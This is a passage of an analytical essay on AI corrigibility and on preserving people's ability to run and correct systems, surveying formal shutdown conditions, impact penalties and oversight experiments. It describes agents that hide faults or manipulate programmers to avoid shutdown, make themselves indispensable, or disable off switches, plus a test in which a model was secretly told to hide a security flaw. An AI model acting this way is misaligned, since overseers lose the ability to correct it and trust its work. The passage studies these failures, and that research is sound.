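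Mathematics now has a large-scale test of this. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an unreleased model, described in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection contained 722 papers, and about 45% of them came with code in Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. Someone who trusts that program doesn't have to follow the proof.

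People still have to understand what Lean has proved. The Xena post gives a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly, but other statements are much longer. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups.

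Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. Similarly, a company that saw "checked in Lean" on its invoicing system could wrongly assume that the proof covered the tax rules when it covered only the arithmetic.

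If the statement is right, though, proof can replace understanding for some purposes. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that there is now little doubt about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, even though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible". Without Lean, mathematicians might have spent years deciding whether to believe it.

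Avigad and colleagues also show that proving a result correct doesn't ensure that people can easily build on it. The company Math, Inc. produced AI-written Lean code for a result on packing spheres. The code was correct, but after trying to clean it up, the team already working on that result found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. AI can produce results that are both correct and useful to people, though. Mathematicians did build on OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

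Software can benefit in a similar way. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the language's creator, describes an AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, which is far stronger than passing tests. But compression has an unusually clear goal, since unpacking a compressed file should give back the original. An invoicing system has to follow tax laws that change and contracts that people interpret differently. It also has to keep running on real machines, and a proof can't restore service when a server fails.

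Verification therefore weakens the argument from correction, because it reduces how much people have to understand, but it doesn't defeat the argument. If an agent can prove that the invoicing code follows a specification, the engineers may not need to read the code, but someone still has to read the specification, notice when it is wrong and know how to change it. People might be better able to correct the system if it has a short specification that an accountant can follow than if every engineer has skimmed its code.

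### Competition

Even if restraint is a good idea, a company that practices it may lose business to one that doesn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes a scenario in which countries agree to slow automation, but any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage, and the economies of those that comply shrink. By the time people recognize the problem, automated systems run so much of the economy that shutting them down would cause it to collapse.

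*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about cooperation between the most powerful actors. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish cheating later. That may be right for governments and large AI developers, but it won't help thousands of invoicing companies that have no agreement with one another. They would need a common rule, like the aviation rules that require every airline to train its pilots, so that no airline gains by skipping the training.

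Competition is a much stronger objection to preserving the need for engineers than to preserving their ability. A company that chooses C over B gives up one point in ten but gets a safer system, so it may prefer C even if no rule requires it. A company that keeps engineers it doesn't need, in order to preserve their influence in society, pays the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit.

### Requested, foreseeable and unnoticed reductions

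Whether an agent should reduce dependence on people also depends on what its principal, the person or organization it acts for, has asked it to do. If the company tells the agent to make the three engineers unnecessary, reducing dependence on them is the objective, not a side effect.

The agent should generally comply with such a request if it is legal. An agent that secretly kept the engineers necessary would be putting its own judgment above its principal's, which goes against corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from the people in charge. But the agent can ask what the company means. A manager who wants the engineers to be unnecessary probably wants to stop paying for routine repairs, but may not want a system that nobody can restore in an emergency. Both B and C fit the request, so the agent should explain the difference and let the manager choose.

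More often, the company just asks for fewer failures, and the agent can foresee that its preferred solution would leave the engineers unable to take over. It should then warn the company before making the change. A good warning would explain that the engineers would probably be unable to restore service without an agent, and that another design would avoid most of this with only minor drawbacks. A vague warning such as "This may affect maintainability" would be useless. If nobody is available to answer, the agent should prefer the version that is easier to undo. It shouldn't warn about every minor edit, because that would cause approval fatigue.

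An agent can't warn anyone about a loss it doesn't notice, but before a large change it can ask quick questions, such as who maintains the system and who would restore it in an outage. It can also keep the old version and record why it made each decision, so that people can recover more easily if someone discovers a loss later. Some duty to look for losses is important, because if developers penalized agents only for losses the agents had foreseen, training might favor agents that avoided finding out.

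Even a careful agent will miss some losses, because they build up over hundreds of small edits. The company has to look for these itself, for instance by occasionally asking its engineers to run the system without help.

### People the agent does not work for

The manager can accept a risk for the company, but people who are not the agent's principals will bear some of it. Customers may wait weeks for refunds after an outage, and the engineers may lose their jobs.

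The agent is poorly placed to represent these people. It doesn't know what most of them want, they never chose it, and if it acted on their behalf without the manager's knowledge, the company could no longer trust it. It can mention them in its warning so that the manager doesn't overlook them by accident. Beyond that, they have to rely on contracts, unions, regulators and courts. These protections are only as strong as people's influence over them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to weaken.

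Choices that are harmless one at a time can also add up to harm. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same invoicing software, and each lets its engineers' knowledge lapse because it expects to be able to hire a specialist in an emergency. The first ten companies are right, because plenty of specialists remain. Once all 1,000 have done this, there are no specialists left to hire and beginners have nowhere to learn, even though each company's agent could have correctly reported that its own change made almost no difference.

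Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar failure among competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. To get their users a seat, the systems learn to make bookings that nobody will use, and the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. As a result, restaurants that appear full have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Aligning each system with its specification would not help, because every system already does what its designers asked.

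An individual agent can't see the total effect across companies, but its developer may be able to. Thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, so a developer's decision about how that model treats people's understanding applies to all of them. A tendency that does very little harm at each company could add up to a lot of harm. This is a reason for developers to set a general rule, even where an agent considering only its own case would see no need for one.

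### Keeping people able instead of needed

A narrower aim avoids most of the objections. The agent would let important systems depend less on people, but would try to preserve people's ability to understand, correct and run those systems without help. It could fix the payroll program so that nobody had to restart it, as long as someone could still repair it. It would have no reason to leave faults in place, and it could use proofs to reduce what people have to learn. The arguments from correction and slow rebuilding would still support this aim, since both are about what people can do in an emergency.

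To meet this aim, a company needs enough people who know each important system, but not everyone has to understand everything. It needs these people most where failure would do serious damage and agents might be unavailable. It may not need to preserve any such knowledge for a disposable prototype.

Skills are hard to keep fresh when they aren't used. Engineers whom the company no longer needs from day to day would have to practice on a system that already works, which is a small amount of make-work. Airlines and fire departments accept this because they expect emergencies, but a company that hasn't had an outage in five years may decide to save the money. An agent can leave behind a system that people could learn, but it can't make the company keep employing anyone who has learned it. So whether people are able to run the system may depend on whether the company needs them to, more than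 the narrower aim assumes.

The narrower aim also gives up most of the argument from need. If the engineers can run the invoicing system but the company can manage without them, they can't make it listen by threatening to resign. Ability still gives people some power as a group. A country whose citizens could run its power stations by hand could switch off a harmful AI system and still have electricity, which would make its laws about AI easier to enforce. But the citizens' ability would not give a government or a company a reason to care what they want. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, agents could fully preserve everyone's abilities and still contribute to gradual disempowerment. Preventing that would depend on who owns AI systems, how governments tax them and whether voters can still change the rules, and an agent repairing an invoicing system controls none of these.

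## What corrigibility already requires of the agent

If agents already have to be corrigible, a separate rule about people's ability to take over may be unnecessary. An agent that leaves engineers unable to restore an invoicing system has arguably made itself harder to correct, because the company now has more to lose by switching it off. Whether this breaches corrigibility depends on the definition. Most definitions focus on protecting the off switch, or the information that reaches the person in charge of it, and deal less with what people can do after they switch the agent off.

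### The original conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, it must:

1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the damage;
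4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The word "ability" in the last condition could have a narrow or a broad meaning. In the narrow sense, programmers can correct an agent if it obeys them and hides nothing. In the broad sense, they must also be able to work out what needs correcting and to cope without the agent. The examples that Soares and colleagues give fit the narrow sense better. For instance, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery should make sure that the machinery also halts when someone presses the button. Option B of the invoicing case, the rewrite that only agents can maintain, is compatible with the narrow sense because both the agent and the new program stop when the company tells them to.

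The duty to repair safety measures might extend to engineers who can restore the service, since they are a safety measure, much like a backup generator. If so, an agent that chose B would at least have to report that the company was losing them. But Soares and colleagues were concerned with programmers who correct the agent itself. The invoicing engineers' job is to correct what the agent has built, so they may have no part in correcting the agent.

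### Why an agent with a fixed goal resists

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximize a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. Such an agent tends to resist correction even if nobody has given it a wish to survive. It judges any change by its current goal, which it will probably achieve less of if the programmers replace that goal. If it learns that the programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake, it has a reason to hide the mistake rather than help fix it.

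Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 points to the agent, a shutdown is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent does nothing, it can expect 6 points. If it can give up 1 point to hide a fault, and this cuts the chance of a shutdown to 10%, it can expect 8.2 points, so it hides the fault. If a shutdown were worth 20 points instead, the agent would give up points to have someone press the button, and might deliberately do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

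Soares and colleagues thought that penalizing deception was a poor solution, because an agent with a reason to mislead people would look for a way to do so that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The same worry applies to a penalty for damaging people's abilities, if the agent still gains from the damage.

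Soares and colleagues gave more attention to Armstrong's idea of utility indifference. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a compensating reward just large enough that it expects to do equally well either way. It then has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent a shutdown, but also no reason to sacrifice anything to prepare for one. They proved that the agent would accept any gain that comes if nobody presses the button, however small, and ignore any harm that follows if somebody does. So it would choose B over C, the rewrite with documentation and practice. B scores 10 and C scores 9 as long as the agent keeps running, and the engineers' lost ability matters only after a shutdown.

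An indifferent agent also takes strange gambles, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It would build a small arm that presses its own button on tails, because it assumes the button stays unpressed and so calculates that the coin must land heads.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a later version by Taylor called causal indifference. The agent adds up how well it would do if someone ordered a shutdown and how well it would do if nobody did, ignoring its own influence on which happens. The agent therefore has a reason to prepare for a shutdown, but whether it protects the engineers depends on what counts as a good shutdown. If the agent only has to stop, B and C are equally good shutdowns and it still chooses B. If the designers also award *K* points for restoring service afterward,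 B is worth 10 + 0.1*K* and C is worth 9 + 0.7*K*, so the agent prefers C when *K* is above about 1.7.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes another way to remove the incentive to resist, which is to train an agent on how well each action would have served its original goal if the agent had rejected all updates. The agent then loses nothing by accepting an update. In navigation puzzles and in coding tasks for language models, agents with such goals accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no updates came. This is real progress on the problem from 2015. But an agent that rates B and C by how they would turn out if nobody corrected it would presumably still prefer B.

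### The stop order that nobody can afford to give

Carey and Everitt pay more attention to the person giving the orders. In their model, the agent acts, a person decides whether to order a shutdown, and the agent responds. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any other agents it has created.
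- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse for them on average.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would, on average, leave the person no worse off than some neutral level, which counts as zero.

An agent that meets all three leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person orders the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

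Vigilance mostly protects the information that reaches the person. An agent can't meet this condition if it lies or withholds facts to avoid a shutdown. But vigilance doesn't require much skill, because someone who knows nothing about a program can be perfectly vigilant by shutting the agent down every time. Carey and Everitt note that better information lets a person do this less often. After option B, engineers who can't tell whether the invoicing code is right would have to stop the agent too often or risk missing a fault.

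Carey and Everitt added caution as a requirement because, without it, an agent could obey every order and keep people vigilant, yet avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Option B can have this effect. Suppose the agent later starts overcharging customers, and the company will lose 50 points unless someone stops the agent. An outage is under way, no other agent is available, and the company would lose 100 points if the recovery failed. The agent has a 0.9 chance of restoring service if it continues. If the company stops it, the engineers have to restore service themselves.

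| What the agent did earlier | Expected loss if the agent continues | Expected loss if the company stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the code | 60 | 20 |
| B: rewrite for agents only | 60 | 90 |
| C: rewrite with documentation and practice | 60 | 30 |

After A or C, the company should stop the agent. After B, it does better to let the agent go on overcharging customers. The agent still meets the conditions of obedience and vigilance, because it would stop immediately if anyone told it to and the manager knows exactly what it is doing.

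Whether B violates caution depends on how likely such an emergency is. Let the neutral level be what the company could expect if the agent had done nothing, and suppose the company keeps the benefits of the agent's work after a shutdown. Let *q* be the chance that an outage then occurs while no other agent is available. B lowers the engineers' chance of restoring service by 0.7, so a shutdown after B is worth 10 − 70*q*, which is negative if *q* is above 1/7. A shutdown after C is worth 9 − 10*q*, which is negative only if *q* is above 0.9. A shutdown after A is worth 6 whatever *q* is, because the engineers are as capable as before.

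Caution therefore rules out B if outages are fairly likely. But it protects the company's overall welfare, of which the engineers' competence is only one part. If B earned 80 points instead of 10, it would pass however little the engineers understood. Carey and Everitt acknowledge a similar gap for manipulation, since a shutdown-instructable agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. B would also pass if the company had a second agent on standby. The company could then safely stop either agent, but not both.

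The formal definition of obedience treats a shutdown as either happening or not. In their discussion, Carey and Everitt add that switching off an agent in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". An agent that had chosen B could not do this, because the engineers could not use the control it returned. B would clearly fail if the definition included this requirement.

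Training an agent to be cautious in this sense would be hard, because calculating whether a shutdown would leave people worse off requires knowing what they value. Designers who could specify that could tell the agent to maximize it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest penalizing large or irreversible effects as a substitute, since this doesn't require a full account of what people want.

### Changing one's mind

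In 2020, Turner proposed another test of control, called non-obstruction. An agent passes if people would still get what they wanted even if they wanted something else. Carey and Everitt formalize this by supposing that the person had different values and acted on them. For every set of values in a chosen range, the agent must leave the person at least as well off as a shutdown would. They prove that an agent passes this formal test exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance, provided that the change in values doesn't make the person less vigilant.

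This test does not require caution, so option B can pass. B even makes the test easier to pass, because the test compares running the agent with shutting it down, and B makes a shutdown worse. Comparing the agent with a world in which the company had never switched it on would fix this. But B might still pass, since the company can get its service restored, its tax rule changed and its records exported as long as the agent is running. B would clearly fail only if the test counted running the system without agents among the things the company might want. Non-obstruction protects people's freedom to choose among goals, and their competence matters only if someone includes it among those goals.

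### Ranked safety values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate values in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Keep the impact of its actions low.
5. Do the task.

Each value has its own score, and Nayebi weights the scores so that success at the task can't make up for a breach of the safety values. Nayebi proved that in a game with one round, the agent's best policy is to always wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth. In a game with many rounds, the probability of a breach has an upper limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the scores and how well it plans.

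An agent could choose option B and still satisfy the values that rank above low impact. The agent asks for approval, and the manager gives it. The off switch works as long as an order to stop shuts the agent down, whatever then happens to the invoices. The truthfulness score penalizes false statements but not silence, so the agent doesn't have to mention the engineers. Only the low-impact requirement could count against B. It uses a version of attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well a list of other goals could be achieved. Nayebi leaves the list largely open, so B is penalized for its effect on the engineers only if a designer adds their ability to work unaided to it.

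Nayebi also adds a "control meter" to the multi-round game to represent a gradual loss of oversight. The meter runs from 0 to 1, and each action raises it by an amount the designer sets according to the action's risk. A corrigible agent must not raise the expected reading above what it would be if the agent did nothing. If the designer based the risk on how much of the engineers' ability an action destroys, B would break this rule, but so would C, which lowers their chance of restoring service from 0.8 to 0.7. Only A would be left among the options that improve the system. The designer would also have to know in advance which actions erode people's control, which is most of the difficulty.

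Nayebi proved that a corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi also assumes vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the overseer is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that the overseer already is. Nayebi's version of caution is also weaker than theirs, because it only requires that a shutdown would be harmless at the start, before the agent has done anything. The agent could later make itself indispensable without violating this assumption.

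### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training AI systems whose one overriding goal is to empower their principals to guide, correct and control them. Harms had argued in an earlier overview, *0. CAST* (2024), that it is probably a bad idea to train corrigibility into an agent as just one of many desirable properties. The argument of Soares and colleagues suggests why, since any other goal may give the agent a reason to resist changes to that goal.

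Under this proposal, the agent should preserve much of what B takes away. It should help its principal understand and control both the agent and the consequences of its actions. Those actions should be straightforward, visible, easy to reverse and understandable to a person who takes time to think about them. Code that only agents can maintain is not understandable in this sense. Potham and Harms also suggest checking whether an agent has neglected any obvious action that would empower people more. An agent that chose B has neglected such actions, because it could have written the documentation and run the practice sessions.

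But the definition protects the principal, who may not be the person losing the skill. If the principal is a manager who could never repair the system, B takes little from the manager. B is a clear failure only if the principal is the whole company, including its engineers.

Potham and Harms wrote many short examples to teach models corrigibility. In one, an AI finds a more efficient warehouse layout but holds back because it would inconvenience the workers who fetch common items by slowing them down. They say this AI isn't corrigible, because it is pursuing something other than people's power to fix its flaws. They also count it as a failure when an AI reconfigures a factory without asking and the machines break down within a week. They approve of an AI that installs a control algorithm on its principal's orders, reports that the algorithm will cause more defects and is ready to undo the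 change.

By these standards, an agent should reject B, or at least ask first, because the company needs the engineers to fix the agent's mistakes, not out of kindness to the engineers. If the manager specifically orders B, the agent should warn the manager what the company would lose and then comply.

Potham and Harms's proposal also treats reasoning about specific long-term consequences as a sign that an agent probably isn't corrigible, which works against the engineers. This makes some sense because an agent that plans far ahead may start steering people toward the future it prefers. But people often lose skill and understanding gradually. An agent that thinks only about its current instruction might make every edit easy to reverse and still leave a system that nobody understands.

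Potham and Harms presented a research plan but no experimental results. They proposed training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and testing whether those models avoid gradually disempowering their principals. Such a test would be directly relevant to the invoicing case.

### When people want to delegate

An agent can also care too much about people's ability to correct it. Carey and Everitt point out that a shutdown-instructable agent might manipulate a person into being vigilant if its other work did enough good to make up for the manipulation. In the invoicing case, the agent might plant small faults to keep the engineers in practice, or exaggerate the risk of an outage so that the manager pays for more training. Soares and colleagues saw a related problem. An agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior above everything else could waste resources checking again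 and again that it could still shut down.

Potham and Harms try to prevent this by making obedience part of corrigibility. In one of their examples, an agent is drawing pictures of cats when its principal leaves the room, and it follows the principal to make sure they stay involved. They count this as a failure, because the agent should empower the principal by doing as it was told. But they accept an agent that follows a tired principal around to keep their attention, as long as it stops when told to, and they admit that a corrigible agent may not be pleasant to be around.

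In their example about drinking, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes the principal temporarily worse at correcting the agent. The agent could secretly give the principal a drug that removes the desire to drink. This would probably make the principal more capable, but it might also shift power from the principal to the agent. So the agent instead openly suggests drinking less and offers the drug, and it accepts the principal's refusal.

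The agent should respond the same way to a manager who doesn't want practice sessions. It can explain the risk and offer to make the sessions shorter. If the manager still says no, the agent shouldn't run them under another name or secretly write slower code to make it easier for the engineers to read. If the manager is tired of warnings, the agent can ask which losses are worth an interruption and log the rest. Potham and Harms describe a similar conversation with a principal who wants the agent to be quieter.

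People who don't want to supervise an agent at all could use one that stops itself whenever a vigilant person would have stopped it. Carey and Everitt call this "shutdown alignment". It takes much less of people's time, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay in control. In their example, a chatbot manipulates and disobeys its user, but correctly works out when the user would be better off without it. That may be good enough while the chatbot is right about what the user values, but not for a user who just wants it to follow instructions.

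A manager's choice of B may be hard to reverse, however. If a new manager wants the engineers back in charge a year later, the agent will obey, but it may need months to teach them a system they have never worked on. The first manager should know how long this would take before choosing B.

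## Writing the aim as a penalty on impact

Carey and Everitt suggested penalizing large or irreversible effects, and Nayebi put low impact among an agent's ranked safety values. Either approach needs a way to turn "impact" into a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a general recipe. At every step, the agent receives

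*total reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline*

The baseline is a state of the world to compare with, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. The weight determines how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of deviation.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent banned from doing anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can be large enough to justify breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't justify walking through a vase. The designer also doesn't have to list everything engineers might one day need to know, which makes a penalty attractive for protecting people's understanding. But what the penalty protects depends on the choice of baseline, deviation measure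 and weight.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem when other things change too, using a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with an unrelated task has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

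The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for it. But this baseline can cause a different problem, called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. Once it has the reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

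*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and takes everything the agent did earlier as given. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. The designer can catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, by simulating what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing more.

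The simulation still misses some cases. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break by default, so the agent doesn't reduce its penalty by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, it would have a reason to close the door, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had never left.

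So neither baseline gives the agent a reason to undo only bad effects, since one gives it a reason to undo good effects too and the other gives it no reason to undo either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved. One proposed remedy keeps rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo its work. They object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, since it would keep earning reward after finishing.

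Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it. The same problem arises when an agent already runs a business process, such as sending a company's invoices. If the agent did nothing, the invoices would stop, and much of the damage it could do would look small by comparison.

### Measuring the deviation

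One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. An agent whose task requires an irreversible step would have no reason to limit its other effects.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 measure, relative reachability, counts how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

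*d*(*s*; *s′*) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the actual state, *s′* is the baseline, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent could get from *s* to *x*. *R* is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if getting there takes time. The "max" means that the penalty counts only losses in reachability.

For example, suppose a room has two vases and nothing else that can change. There are four possible states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, or both broken. If it doesn't matter how long reaching a state takes, all four are reachable from a room with both vases intact. After the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, and the deviation rises to 0.75.

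Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a list of extra goals, called auxiliary goals, and penalizes any change in how well it could pursue them:

*d*(*s*, *a*) = average over goals *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn toward goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. In the original version, the designer adds up the changes and divides the sum by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals if it does nothing.

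The vertical bars mean that the penalty covers gains in the agent's capability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty.

Lindner and colleagues object that a large effect isn't necessarily bad. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Similarly, an agent working on software that simply counted changes to the world might leave out documentation and practice sessions for engineers, because those are changes too.

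Someone therefore has to decide which changes matter. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, illustrate this with an AI whose actions push the Earth slightly off balance, which noticeably shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

### Setting the weight

If the weight is too low, the agent ignores the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score the agent couldn't see. They could do this because they had built the test worlds and knew which behavior was safe.

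A designer who doesn't know this can start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps might go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm. There may be no useful weight where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, as with the weather, because everything the agent does then deviates a lot from the baseline. An agent that predicts consequences more accurately would have more trouble with this problem.

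Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice when the weight has become too low, because the agent may know about long-term effects that people can't foresee. This is a serious problem when the effect is that people lose understanding, because the loss may not show during a trial period.

### From small grids to the Game of Life

The early experiments used gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using either relative reachability or the AUP measure took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to put the rescued vase back. With the stepwise baseline, agents using either measure made neither mistake.

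Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability and with an ordinary agent that had no penalty:

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
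| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison partly reflects the other design choices. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline in these tests and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains too. AUP passed every test only with a perfect model of the grid, and a version that learned by trial and error, without looking ahead, disabled the off switch.

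The most surprising result was that randomly generated auxiliary goals, none of which described crates or people, could prevent side effects. The researchers normally used 30 goals, but as few as five were enough. The penalty's weight mattered more than the number of goals. With any weight above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal.

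In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a much harder test called SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, and it has billions of possible states. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The side effect was damage to green cells, which did not affect its reward.

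This time, the agent had a single auxiliary goal. It first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and another 3.9 million learning its actual task while the weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

In the easiest task, the AUP agent caused 28% as many side effects as the same learning algorithm did without a penalty. In the most chaotic task, where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker in the other two tasks. AUP caused about three quarters as many side effects when the job was to remove cells. In a more crowded version of the easiest task, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. When the researchers raised the penalty's final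 weight well above 0.1, the agent stopped moving.

Turner and colleagues suspect that a penalty based on one random goal can be enough because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder at once. If so, designers can protect things they never thought to list, which was the original hope. But in these SafeLife experiments, the damage was to things on the grid that could also affect the agent's own goals, and the environment included no people who could lose knowledge.

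### A weight that changes during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend AUP to agents built on language models. It would be impractical to calculate how well such an agent could pursue every auxiliary goal, so they let the designer use any scores at all, including ratings from weaker AI models that act as overseers. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works as follows:

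1. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default, and rates how useful each would be.
2. Each overseer scores every action.
3. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's scores.
4. The system carries out the action with the highest usefulness minus weight × penalty.
5. Someone observes how much harm the action did, as a loss from 0 to 1, and the weight changes by *η* × (loss − target), where *η* is a step size.

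Suppose the target is 0.05 and the step size is 0.3. A harmful action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so the weight stays level when one action in 20 does harm, which is the target rate.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix after seeing only four random files from the project.

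| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets but lost much of the benefit of thorough fixes. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 17 percentage points more problems than always choosing the minimal one, and with a 5% target, the method kept only 2.3 of those points. It did better in a text adventure game with moral choices, where a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

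They also compared the method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where the number of animals the agent could harm rose in summer and fell in winter. With a fixed weight of 0.2, AUP did more harm than the adjustable method in summer. In winter it did less harm, but it explored about half as many squares and once waited 33 steps in a row.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. After *n* actions, the average loss is at most

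*target* + (*G*/*η* + 1)/*n*

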